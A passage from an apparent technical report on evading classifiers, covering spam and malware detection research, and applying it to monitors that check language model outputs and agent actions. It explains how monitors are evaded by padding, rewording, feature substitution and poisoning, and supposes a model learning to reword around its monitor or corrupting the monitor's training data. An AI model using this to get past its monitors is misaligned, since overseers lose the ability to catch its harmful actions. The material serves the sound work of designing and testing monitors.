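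Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse. If a set of changes can never get a flagged item past a detector, the detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The verdict itself is one such feature, since those changes can never turn it from "flagged" to "passed". Any detector that withstands unlimited padding is therefore monotone in some sense. The hard part is finding features that an evader can't lower and that also distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

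### What the guarantee costs

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) considered how easily an attacker could change each feature used by an existing malware detector. They dropped the features that an attacker could easily change in both directions and kept the rest. The table shows some of their decisions.

| Property of the program | What an attacker can easily do | Decision |
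|---|---|---|
| Library functions it imports | Add unnecessary ones, but not remove the ones it uses | Keep |
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it, but not obtain one | Keep, and count a missing signature as suspicious |
| Which packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) it uses | Switch to a different one | Merge into one feature for using any packer |
| Network addresses it contacts | Move to other addresses | Drop |
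| Sequences of calls to Windows | Break them up with calls that do nothing | Drop |

A monotone classifier can still use evidence that a file is benign, such as a digital signature, as long as an evader can't fake it. Incer and colleagues counted only signatures from well-known companies, because an attacker can easily create a new identity and use it to sign malware.

These decisions left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features. Incer and colleagues then trained 1,000 small decision trees whose scores add up, constrained so that increasing a feature's value could never lower the total score. They trained the classifier on files scanned before a certain date, tested it on the next 40,000 scans, and repeated this for five dates. On average it detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%.

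Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. They removed features and imposed the constraint at the same time, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from each. Neither classifier was under attack in this comparison. Once attackers pad their files, nothing limits how far the ordinary classifier's 74.6% could fall.

A defender can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging whatever either one flags. In one test, a monotone classifier detected 56% of malware, an ordinary one detected 69%, and the two together detected 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%. Padding could hide the 17% that only the ordinary classifier detected, but not the 56% that the monotone classifier detected.

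The guarantee also does not cover malware written from scratch. The monotone classifier trained on files from before 22 March 2013 detected 57% of the malware that arrived just after that date, but only 44% of the malware that arrived after 3 June 2014. Its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6% between the two periods.

Microsoft took up the idea and added monotone logistic regression models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It says these models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both and combines the results. It later used three monotone models. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft doesn't say how much of that malware was deliberately padded or how many harmless files the model blocked, so the figure is better evidence that monotone models help than of how much they help.

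One of Microsoft's examples is LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers signed with a valid certificate to make it look legitimate. The certificate had no effect on the monotone models. Microsoft also argues that these models are key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance. That follows from the proof if the models measure only features that pasted strings can't lower.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies monotone classifiers to records of what a program does when it runs. Each new line in the record can only increase the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless-looking activity can't hide an earlier malicious action. The defender can also act as soon as the probability crosses the threshold, because later activity can't lower it.

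For spam, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) trained a filter without negative weights on 75,419 messages. Lowd and Meek had thought that frequent retraining was the only effective answer to good-word attacks, but this filter prevents such attacks even if the spammer knows the best words to add, so the spammer has to write substantially different spam. Such a filter can miss much more of the ordinary spam, though, as Jorgensen and colleagues found with one that used only words typical of spam.

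### Removing and moving instead of adding

A monotone classifier gives no guarantee against an evader who removes features. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers whose features were paths through the tree of objects that makes up a PDF file. The monotone classifiers provably kept detecting about 99% of malicious files no matter what the attacker inserted. When the attacker could instead delete one main branch of the tree, they could guarantee detection for fewer than 9% of files.

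Deleting parts of malware often breaks it, which gives the defender some protection. One attack calculated the smallest set of feature changes that would get each file past a monotone classifier. It succeeded for all 3,416 test files with at most 15 changes each, but when Chen and colleagues built the corresponding PDFs, none were still malicious, because the changes had deleted the part that did the harm.

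An attack designed for monotone classifiers got around this problem by moving the malicious code elsewhere in the file, where it would still run, and then deleting what was left in the original location. Every file tested evaded a monotone classifier with 100 trees, with at most 10 feature changes. The classifier had measured the code's location, which the attacker could change while keeping the code.

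Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to keep flagging a malicious file after an attacker inserted or deleted anything within a single main branch. This guarantee covers far fewer insertions than monotonicity does, but it also covers deletions. An attack adapted to this network needed at least 263 feature changes to get a file past it. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 1.8% to 1.9% for the monotone classifiers. The network made evasion more laborious, but attackers eventually got every file past it.

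### Conserved features

If a monotone classifier is only as good as its features are hard to remove, a defender needs to know which features the evader has to keep. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would destroy the harmful function. They studied conserved features in several PDF malware detectors, mainly one that records which of 6,087 paths are present in the file's structure.

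To find the conserved features, the researchers deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and opened each resulting file in a test environment. If the file still behaved maliciously, the deleted object wasn't necessary. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file, and counted it as necessary only if this also stopped the malicious behaviour. Some features were necessary in some files but not in others, so the researchers dropped those that were unnecessary at least three times as often as they were necessary.

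The eight remaining features included the path to code that runs when the file opens, but also the path to the document's pages, which any normal PDF has. The researchers then tested several versions of the detector against an attack that started from 100 malicious files. The attack repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects, guided by the detector's scores, and keeps only files that still work.

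| Version of the detector | Files that the attack failed to get through |
|---|---|
| Original | 16% |
| Retrained on abstract changes to the features | 62% |
| Retrained on abstract changes that leave the eight conserved features alone | 87% |
| Retrained on the real attack | 96% |
| Using only the eight conserved features | 100% |

The abstract changes in the second row alter the list of features directly, so the detector trains partly on malware that wouldn't work. Forbidding changes to eight of the 6,087 features made the training examples realistic enough to raise the detector's robustness from 62% to 87%.

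The detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted the attack completely but wasn't very accurate. Tong and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that flagged any PDF containing JavaScript, a programming language that can run inside documents. The rule missed 14% of malicious files and flagged 4% of harmless ones. With its threshold adjusted to flag the same share of harmless files, the detector missed 11% of malicious ones. If 1 file in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 in 450 of the detector's flags would be correct.

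Standard methods of choosing features don't reliably find the conserved ones. When Tong and colleagues used a common statistical method to select the eight most useful features, only three were conserved. The method had to select 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. Statistical methods look for differences between harmful and harmless files, and some of the largest differences exist only because attackers haven't bothered to remove them. For example, malicious PDFs often don't name an author, but an attacker could add a name in seconds. These methods can also overlook features that malware may need, such as the path to a document's pages, because harmless files have them too.

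### When conserved features fail

Attackers can also get past detectors that use only conserved features. One attack put malicious JavaScript into harmless PDFs, at paths too rare to be among the recorded features, and got a considerable share of files past these detectors. Another exploited the PDF format's two ways of writing a label, in ordinary letters or as character codes. PDF readers treat the two as the same, but one of the detectors recognised only ordinary letters. This attack reduced the robustness of that detector's conserved-features version to 0%.

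The code still had to run in both cases, so it kept the function that the researchers had identified. But the detector measured a particular sign of that function, and the attackers removed the sign while keeping the function. Tong and colleagues had tested which objects an attacker could delete or replace, which couldn't reveal that an attacker might spell a label differently.

Conserved features were more durable when the detector used them together with all the other features. After retraining on abstract changes that left the conserved features alone, the second detector still caught 98% of files with respelled labels. Retraining on one real attack generalised much worse. Most detectors that had become highly resistant to the attack in the table caught 0% of files from a different attack, which only added features, while the versions retrained with conserved features caught them all.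 Tong and colleagues don't fully explain why the combined detectors stay robust after an attacker has disguised the conserved features. Retraining may have made these detectors spread their weight over many features, so that losing a few made little difference.

### Swapping one feature for another

The respelled label is an example of feature cross-substitution, in which an evader replaces one feature with another that serves the same purpose (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014, *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*). In email, the substitute might be a synonym, such as "cash" for "money", or the same word with two letters swapped. Lowd and Meek's cost formula overestimates how hard this is, because it counts removing "money" and adding "cash" as two separate changes. Li and Vorobeychik's version groups equivalent features and counts only the easiest substitution within the group.

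Substitution works especially well against monitors that use few features. Developers often drop features that add little accuracy, which makes a model smaller and less likely to overfit its training data. Suppose a monitor flags messages that score above 1, and it gives "money" a weight of 1.5 and "cash" a weight of 1.3. The two words mostly occur in the same kinds of message, so the developer drops "cash" with almost no loss of accuracy. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" now lowers the score from 1.5 to 0. If the developer had kept both features, the score would have fallen only to 1.3, and the monitor would still have flagged the message.

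Li and Vorobeychik tested four types of classifier on Enron's email, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. Without an attacker, accuracy stopped improving after a certain number of words, which is where a developer would normally stop adding them. When a simulated spammer adapted its messages to the classifier, the best number of words was usually higher. Evasion accounted for most of the errors when much of the mail was spam, and letting the spammer swap similar words often made the errors worse.

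To fix this, they replaced each group of equivalent words with a single feature that records whether any of them occurs. This often worked better than Brückner and Scheffer's game-based filters on Enron's email, but it did relatively poorly on the Ling-Spam collection. A more elaborate method, which calculated the spammer's best response and trained the filter against it, did better than the existing alternatives on all three collections they tried. It also kept more features when the simulated spammer could send more test messages.

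Grouping can also make a feature monotone. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two Windows commands that can each create a file. Replacing one with the other lowers the count of the first command but leaves their combined count unchanged. Incer and colleagues merged two ways of importing a library function for the same reason.

But grouping isn't enough by itself. Tong and colleagues attacked an updated version of the detector with 6,087 features. Its designers had merged equivalent paths, partly to make evasion harder, which left 961 features. It withstood only 2% of attacks, compared with 16% for the older version. It's unclear why, but the attacker may have had fewer features to change.

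Li and Vorobeychik's warning is consistent with Incer and colleagues' decision to drop half of their features, because the risk depends on how a developer chooses what to drop. Incer and colleagues dropped features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, and grouped some of the equivalents that remained. A developer who instead drops features because they are redundant on ordinary data may keep the easily changed feature and discard the one that would have caught its substitute.

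### Which properties of text are tied to its function?

A small change can stop malware from working. The same is true of text that a computer acts on, such as a command that an AI agent runs or an address that it sends a message to. Text written for people depends less on its exact form, because a person can understand the same content in many different wordings.

Tong and colleagues suggest that a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature of spam, and that a particular database command could be one in attacks on databases. The malware results are a reason to be careful with such examples. Li and Vorobeychik point out that many Unix commands have equivalents, so an attacker can copy a file without the usual copy command. Incer and colleagues dropped network addresses because attackers can move their servers, and an attacker can likewise replace a link to one particular website.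 It is harder for an attacker to give up the more general property, such as copying a file or including some working link.

The table applies this reasoning to text. Tong and colleagues measured how hard features are to change in PDFs, but nobody has done the same for language models, so the ordering is a rough judgement.

| Property of the text | What changing it would cost an evader |
|---|---|
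| Tone, formatting and politeness | Almost nothing |
| Vocabulary | Little, unless the reader needs an exact term |
| The names, quantities and steps in a set of instructions | Some or all of their usefulness |
| A particular link or command | The effort of finding an equivalent, if there is one |
| Having any working link, when the aim is to get the reader to a website | The main purpose of the message |
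| The recipient, when the aim is to reach one particular person | The main purpose of the message, unless somebody else can pass it on |
| The effect of a command, such as deleting a file | The harm itself |

Cheap monitors often measure the properties near the top. Luo and Gowda's jailbreak monitor, for example, measured stock instructional phrases.

Properties further down the table are harder for an evader to give up, but they also tend to be more common in harmless text. Most emails with a link are harmless, and so are most commands that delete a file. As the JavaScript rule showed, making a feature more general usually makes it harder to evade but produces more false positives. A monitor can recover some accuracy by taking the task into account, since deleting a file is more suspicious if the user asked only for a summary of it. That requires comparing the output with the request, which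 a list of words can't do.

Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features in PDFs by deleting parts and running the rest in a test environment. A developer could do the same with an agent's commands. Prose can't be checked automatically in this way, and the search would have to cover rewordings as well as deletions.

### Padding and rewriting

A monotone text monitor is easy to build from word counts by allowing only weights of zero or more. It would have to leave out several common text features, including average sentence length and the proportion of suspicious words, which both change when somebody adds harmless text. It would also have to leave out features for pairs of adjacent words, because an evader can put another word between them, just as malware authors can break up a sequence of calls to Windows. The monitor also has to read the whole text, or an evader could push the harmful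 part out of view by adding words at the start.

The monitor would have two drawbacks even if no one tried to evade it. Words such as "not", or a clear refusal, could never lower the score, although they often show that a text is harmless. Long texts would also tend to score higher because they contain more words, so many false positives would probably be long documents. A developer could set a higher threshold for longer texts, but then padding would work again, because an evader could add harmless text to get the higher threshold.

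How well a monotonic classifier resists evasion depends on which features it measures. The earlier limit on how far an evader can lower a linear score still applies, but padding the text no longer helps, so the limit depends only on how hard features are to remove. Suspicious vocabulary takes almost no effort to remove, because a fluent writer can replace it throughout a passage, and monotonicity does nothing to prevent this rewriting.

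A monotone monitor therefore works better on an agent's record of actions than on its prose. If the monitor records the effects of commands, such as which files changed and where data went, the agent can't lower its score by rewording its messages or doing more harmless work. It would have to leave out the harmful action or find one with the same result that the monitor doesn't record. When the harm lies in what a person learns from reading a text, the monitor can use only the content, which simple measurements capture poorly.

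## Does retraining keep the monitor ahead?

Retraining can restore much of the accuracy a monitor loses to evasion, as long as someone finds and labels the new evasions before the evaders change tactics again. Spam filters and malware detectors depend on regular retraining and lose accuracy quickly without it. If developers also use a monitor's verdicts to train the AI model it checks, the model can learn to evade the monitor.

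### The retraining loop

Lowd and Meek's filters recovered from a good-word attack after one round of retraining, but a spammer could then have searched for new words. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, repeat the process until the simulated spammer runs out of options:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled data.
2. For each bad item, find the version that an evader would choose against this classifier, given the cost of each change.
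3. Add every new version to the training data, labelled as bad.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when step 2 produces nothing new.

In the mortgage example, the first round of retraining adds spam containing "meeting" and "thanks", which makes those words less useful to the spammer. The next round adds spam padded with whatever good words are left.

Write β for the classifier's weights, O(β, x) for the version that an evader would send instead of x, and ℓ for the loss on one item, which is never negative. Leaving out a penalty for large weights, the classifier's total loss under attack is

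L_attack(β) = Σ ℓ(x) over harmless items + Σ ℓ(O(β, x)) over bad items

When the loop stops, the training data already contain O(β, x) for every bad item, together with the originals and all the earlier evasions. The extra items can only add to the loss, so

L_attack(β) ≤ L_training(β)

A low loss on the final training data therefore guarantees a low loss when evaders disguise those same bad items. But the training loss may not be low. If an evader can make spam look exactly like legitimate mail, the data will contain identical items with opposite labels, and no classifier can label both correctly.

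The guarantee also fails if real evaders find better disguises than the simulated evader does. Finding the exact best disguise is often too hard, so Li and colleagues use a search that improves one feature at a time from several random starting points. The proof also requires the developer to keep every old evasion. Removing some to restore the original balance of bad and harmless items invalidates the proof and could let the classifier cycle, as Dalvi and colleagues' filter did.

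In practice, the retraining loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron email with 30 features, it did nearly as well as a method that directly minimises the loss under attack, which is too slow to use with many more features. But the defender in these experiments generates the evasions itself, so it gets every one immediately and with the correct label.

### How long spam techniques lasted

Real spammers dropped many of their techniques, but far from all, after filters began to detect them. In 2006, Pu and Webb tracked spam techniques using the rules of SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points for each rule a message matches. They found that 48% of the techniques died out, 13% persisted and 39% fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern, according to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and got 51%,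 31% and 18% respectively. They had to devise their own definitions and counted techniques as extinct even if they had hardly ever appeared, so the 51% is probably too high.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The version released in January 2007 matched more rules than any other version for over 65% of the spam from 2006. That share fell to less than 30% for the spam from 2007. The developers had access to the 2006 spam when they wrote this version, so some of the drop would have happened even if spammers had ignored it.

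Some spam techniques became rarer, while others persisted or spread. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and invalid dates fell from 23% to 4%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%. Of the ten persistent techniques that Calais Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving mail server. Spammers had moved to sending mail through hijacked computers, and they probably couldn't change how those computers identified themselves as easily as they could change a subject line. A public rule can also stay useful for a long time. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) describes one that matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail.

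Many spammers never adapted. About 41% of the messages belonged to a group that most versions of SpamAssassin detected easily, including versions released years apart. Each new version also dropped between 122 and 347 old rules, and by 2010 there were signs that some old techniques were coming back. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together, which has the same purpose as keeping the old evasions in Li and colleagues' loop.

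### How quickly malware detectors decay

Researchers have measured detector decay most thoroughly for Android malware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested Drebin, a detector that computes a weighted sum of an app's properties, such as the permissions it requests. When they randomly split apps from 2014 to 2016 into training and test sets, Drebin's F1 score was 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, the score was 0.58. A second detector fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A random split lets a detector train on relatives of the test malware that wouldn't have existed yet in real use.

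In an extended study, also called *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), Drebin's average F1 score fell from 0.72 in the first year after training to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and fourth.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the record to 2025 with about a million apps. They trained a decision-tree classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014.

| Test period | Detection rate | False positive rate |
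|---|---|---|
| Same period as training | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 35.9% | 1.3% |

The detection rate varied a lot from year to year but clearly fell overall. The false positive rate also fell, so a developer who only counted false alarms would have thought the classifier was improving.

Changes in Android and its harmless apps cause some of this decay, but deliberate evasion certainly contributes. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware authors often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

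Windows malware detectors seem to decay more slowly. In Saul and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used properties of a program file fell from an F1 score of 0.975 to 0.91 over a year. Their system, which combined that classifier with a language model and rules about what a program does when it runs, stayed at 0.975 without retraining. The language model wrote the rules from one month of malware, and the researchers discarded any rule that flagged a harmless program from the same month. New malware often behaves like old malware even when the file looks different, which fits earlier evidence that evaders find it hard to change features tied to the harmful function.

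### What the labels cost

Kan and colleagues also retrained Drebin every month for four years. When they labelled only some of the new apps, they chose the ones with the least certain classifications. The table also shows how long the labelling would take at 80 apps a day, the rate they quote as an estimate for an average company.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels | Days of labelling | Average F1 |
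|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 126 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.79 |

The first 1% of labels brought nearly half of the total improvement. Labelling all four years of apps would take almost seven years of work, and the detector would still score below the 0.85 it reached on a random split, because each month brings malware unlike anything in the training data.

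Labels also arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. Benchmarks have sometimes left out this delay. The 2005 spam test at the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition, assumed an ideal user who gave the filter the correct label after every message. The 2006 test added delayed feedback, as Cormack (2007) reports in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*.

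A developer can save effort by retraining only when the incoming data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) found that this was about as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and required far fewer rounds of retraining. One of the paper's methods needs no labels. It learns what typical files look like and detects changes in the share of unusual ones. But it would be poor at detecting rare evasions, because if 1 output in 10,000 is bad, the bad outputs can change completely without noticeably changing the overall share of unusual outputs.

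### The evasions that nobody labels

A monitor doesn't flag the language model outputs that evade it, so they may never reach anyone suspicious enough to label them for retraining. This is less of a problem with spam, because recipients see the message and can report it, and with malware, because people can detect it from the damage it does.

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 60 of those. Reviewers read only the flagged outputs, so they find those 60 and miss the other 40. If the developer treats everything unflagged as harmless, the 40 evasions enter the training data with the wrong label. Retraining on this data trains the monitor to treat their wording as a sign of harmless text. The monitor also appears to detect 100% of bad outputs when measured on the same data.

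Reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged outputs, but only about 1 in 25,000 would be bad. Labelling the outputs that the monitor is least certain about, as Kan and colleagues did, would be more efficient against an evader who stops just below the threshold. This method would miss an evader who makes more changes than necessary and gets a very low score. The developer therefore needs another source of labels, such as a slower monitor that uses different evidence, or reports of harm.

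### When attackers write the training data

Retraining a monitor on live data gives attackers a way to corrupt it. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter by sending it emails full of ordinary words. The emails were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat their words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. When each attack email contained 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A user would probably turn such a filter off, which would let all the spam through.

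The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A limit on email length would stop this version of the attack, but an attacker could spread the words over more emails.

A more selective attack was meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change that message's classification in 60% of cases, using 300 attack emails against a mailbox of 5,000. The test covered only 20 target messages.

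Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trained small filters with and without each new email, and rejected the email if including it made a filter much worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a preliminary test, this caught every attack email of the first kind and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It didn't work against the selective attack, because the damage appears only when the target message arrives. The second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter labelled nearly all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

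A monitored model may write nearly all of its monitor's training data, far more than the small share that spammers contribute to a spam filter's. To corrupt the monitor, the model would need a reason to do so and would need to know that its outputs were going into the training data, so deliberate corruption is probably a smaller risk than missing labels. Outside users who can prompt the model resemble the attackers in Nelson and colleagues' experiments more closely than the model does.

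### When the verdicts also train the model

When a filter blocks a spam message, the filter's owner gains an example to learn from, and the spammer learns at most that one message failed. If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, however, each flagged output also changes the model. The number of flags falls whether the model behaves better or only rewords the same behaviour, so the developer can't tell from that number which has happened.

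If the developer finds some of the reworded outputs by other means, retrains the monitor, and resumes training the model against it, training will favour whatever wording the updated monitor misses. The training process gets the updated monitor's scores immediately, whereas spammers had to notice that a new filter had hurt their business and then work out why.

This resembles Li and colleagues' loop, with the model's training in place of the simulated evader, but the guarantee doesn't carry over. Their loop starts from items that the defender knows are bad, so the disguised versions come with labels. Here, somebody has to find the bad outputs among those that passed the monitor. Their loop also ends only when the evader has no new move against the final classifier. If a developer trains the model again after the last monitor update, the model can adapt to that monitor. The loop may also never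 end in practice, because a fluent writer can reword a text in so many ways.

The developer can keep the advantage of retraining with a held-out monitor, one whose verdicts are never used to train or select the model. The developer can then retrain the monitor on discovered evasions without also training the model to evade the updated version. The developer still has to find those evasions and keep the monitor's verdicts out of later training data.

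## Is there a limit to what any text monitor can detect?

Harmful and harmless outputs sometimes have identical text, so no monitor that uses only the text can tell them apart. The more often this happens, the less accurate even the best text monitor can be. Cheap monitors can be much less accurate than this limit allows because they measure so little of the text.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Let h(x) be the probability that a harmless output is the text x, and b(x) the probability that a bad output is. Then

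TV = ½ Σ |b(x) − h(x)| = 1 − Σ min(b(x), h(x))

where the sums cover every possible text. Suppose a model's outputs take only four forms.

| Form | Share of harmless outputs | Share of bad outputs | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The last column is the overlap, which adds up to 50%, so TV is 0.5. A monitor that flags C and D, the forms more common among bad outputs, detects 70% of bad outputs and flags 20% of harmless ones. The gap between those two rates equals TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that a detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so no monitor can do better. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the same limit as an error rate. If bad and harmless outputs are equally common, even the best monitor misclassifies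 ½(1 − TV) of them, which is 25% here.

### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to limit the AUROC of any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof comes from research on how well software can distinguish machine-written text from human writing, but it applies to any two distributions. At a false positive rate of f, the detection rate is at most f + TV or 1, whichever is lower, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, this limit rises from TV at f = 0 to 1 at f = 1 − TV, then stays flat. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV²)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV, which add up to the formula, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

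With a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

The best monitor's AUROC lies between (1 + TV)/2 and the ceiling, depending on how the two distributions differ. In the example with four forms, it is 0.81.

Rare events require a much larger TV. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector can't catch 90% of its targets at a false positive rate of 1% unless TV is at least 0.89. But TV alone doesn't determine how useful a monitor will be. A TV of 0.5 could mean that half of the bad outputs are unlike anything harmless and the other half are indistinguishable from harmless text. A monitor could then detect half of the bad outputs with no false alarms. In the example with four forms, TV is also 0.5, but a monitor that flags only form D still has a false positive rate of 5%, which is far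 too high when bad outputs are rare.

### Why measuring less lowers the ceiling

Reducing a text to a few features can lower TV or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. If φ(x) is the list of features that a monitor measures,

TV between φ(bad) and φ(harmless) ≤ TV between bad and harmless

A monitor has to treat all texts with the same features alike. Someone who reads the whole text could use any flagging rule available to the monitor, as well as others, so the monitor's best rule can't be better than the reader's.

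"Take the tablets with food, not alcohol" and "Take the tablets with alcohol, not food" contain the same words. If every harmless output were the first sentence and every bad output were the second, TV would be 1 and any reader could tell them apart. But for a monitor that only records which words occur, TV would be 0 and the AUROC would be 0.5, whatever weights it used.

A cheap monitor measures only some features of a text, so an evader only has to make its text resemble harmless text in those features. The monitor's failure is therefore no evidence that a full reader would fail.

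In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) estimated the best possible AUROC for distinguishing text written by GPT-2, an early language model, from human writing. It was 58% for a detector that used single words and 97% for one that used strings of six words. The 97% is probably too high because the estimate came from only 500 passages of each kind. In a sample that small, most six-word strings occur only once, which makes the two sets look more different than they are.

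Nobody can calculate TV exactly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues sorted the words and parts of words that GPT-2 uses into five groups, then compared sequences of groups rather than of words. The estimated TV between GPT-2's text and human writing fell as the model got larger. But sorting words into groups discards information, so larger models might still differ from people in ways that this method can't detect.

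### Judging many texts together

A developer can often collect many outputs from the same model. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that judging them together can make up for a small total variation distance (TV). Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 5% of a well-behaved model's outputs and 15% of a misbehaving model's outputs. One output reveals very little about which model wrote it. But out of 1,000 outputs, the phrase should appear in about 50 if the model is well-behaved and about 150 if it is misbehaving. A rule that flags a model when 100 or more outputs contain the phrase would almost never be wrong.

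In general, the TV between two sets of n independent texts is at least

1 − 2exp(−n·TV²/2)

where the TV in the formula is the distance for a single text. With a TV of 0.1 and 1,000 texts, this is 1 − 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.987. The best monitor's AUROC is then above 0.99, compared with at most 0.595 for a single text. (Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best detector always reaches Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling. The example with four forms shows that it doesn't, but the conclusion holds anyway, because the AUROC is at least (1 + TV)/2.)

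The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance for one text. To guarantee a combined TV of 0.98, a developer needs 37 texts if the TV for one text is 0.5, about 920 if it is 0.1, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01.

Schnell points out that the two results don't conflict. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as two distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence it takes to detect whatever difference remains. A longer text can help just as more texts can, but Schnell adds that this isn't guaranteed. If an agent takes one harmful step in a long, otherwise ordinary transcript, the rest of the transcript may add no evidence.

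### When more texts don't help

Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account run by either a person or a bot. All its posts come from the same source, so each one adds evidence. The method would suit a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model writes differently from the old one, but not one who has to decide whether to block a particular command. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the argument depends on being able to collect several texts or a longer one. A model that misbehaves only once produces a single bad text, and the harm may be done before anyone compares it with others.

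Rare misbehaviour causes nearly as much difficulty. If a share r of a model's outputs are bad, the TV between its outputs and those of a well-behaved model is only r times the TV between bad and harmless outputs. With 1 bad output in 10,000 and a TV of 0.1 between bad and harmless outputs, the overall TV is 0.00001, and the guarantee would require about 92 billion texts. In the earlier example, a million harmless outputs would contain the phrase about 50,000 times, give or take about 220 by chance. Replacing 100 of the million outputs with bad ones would add only about 10 occurrences, well within that chance variation.

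That guarantee covers the least favourable case, and a developer may need far fewer texts if the bad outputs are distinctive. For example, a phrase that never occurs in harmless text identifies a bad output the first time it appears. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives a formula for the boundary between rare signals that a test can detect and those that it can't, which depends on how strong the evidence is in the most extreme items. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* explains, for several kinds of data, that collecting more items eventually reveals a signal above the boundary, but a signal below it becomes impossible to distinguish from no signal. Detecting a signal this way shows only that some outputs are bad, not which ones.

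The formula for n texts also assumes that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended it to texts that come in related groups, such as sentences on the same topic. Detection then requires more texts when the groups are larger or the texts within them are more closely related. At the extreme, 1,000 outputs that all follow one template provide little more evidence than one output. The extension covers fairly simple connections between texts, but a model that can see its earlier outputs might write later ones to make the whole set look ordinary.

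### Monitors weaker than the model

The AUROC ceiling applies even to a monitor with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of both distributions. Real monitors have neither, and two sets of texts can differ greatly in ways that no fast program can detect. Encryption relies on this, since an encrypted message isn't random but looks random to anyone without the key.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to filters that check a language model's prompts or outputs. Its main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to create but take a minimum amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have proposed several, including one that relies on a long series of multiplications that apparently only the puzzle's creator can shorten.

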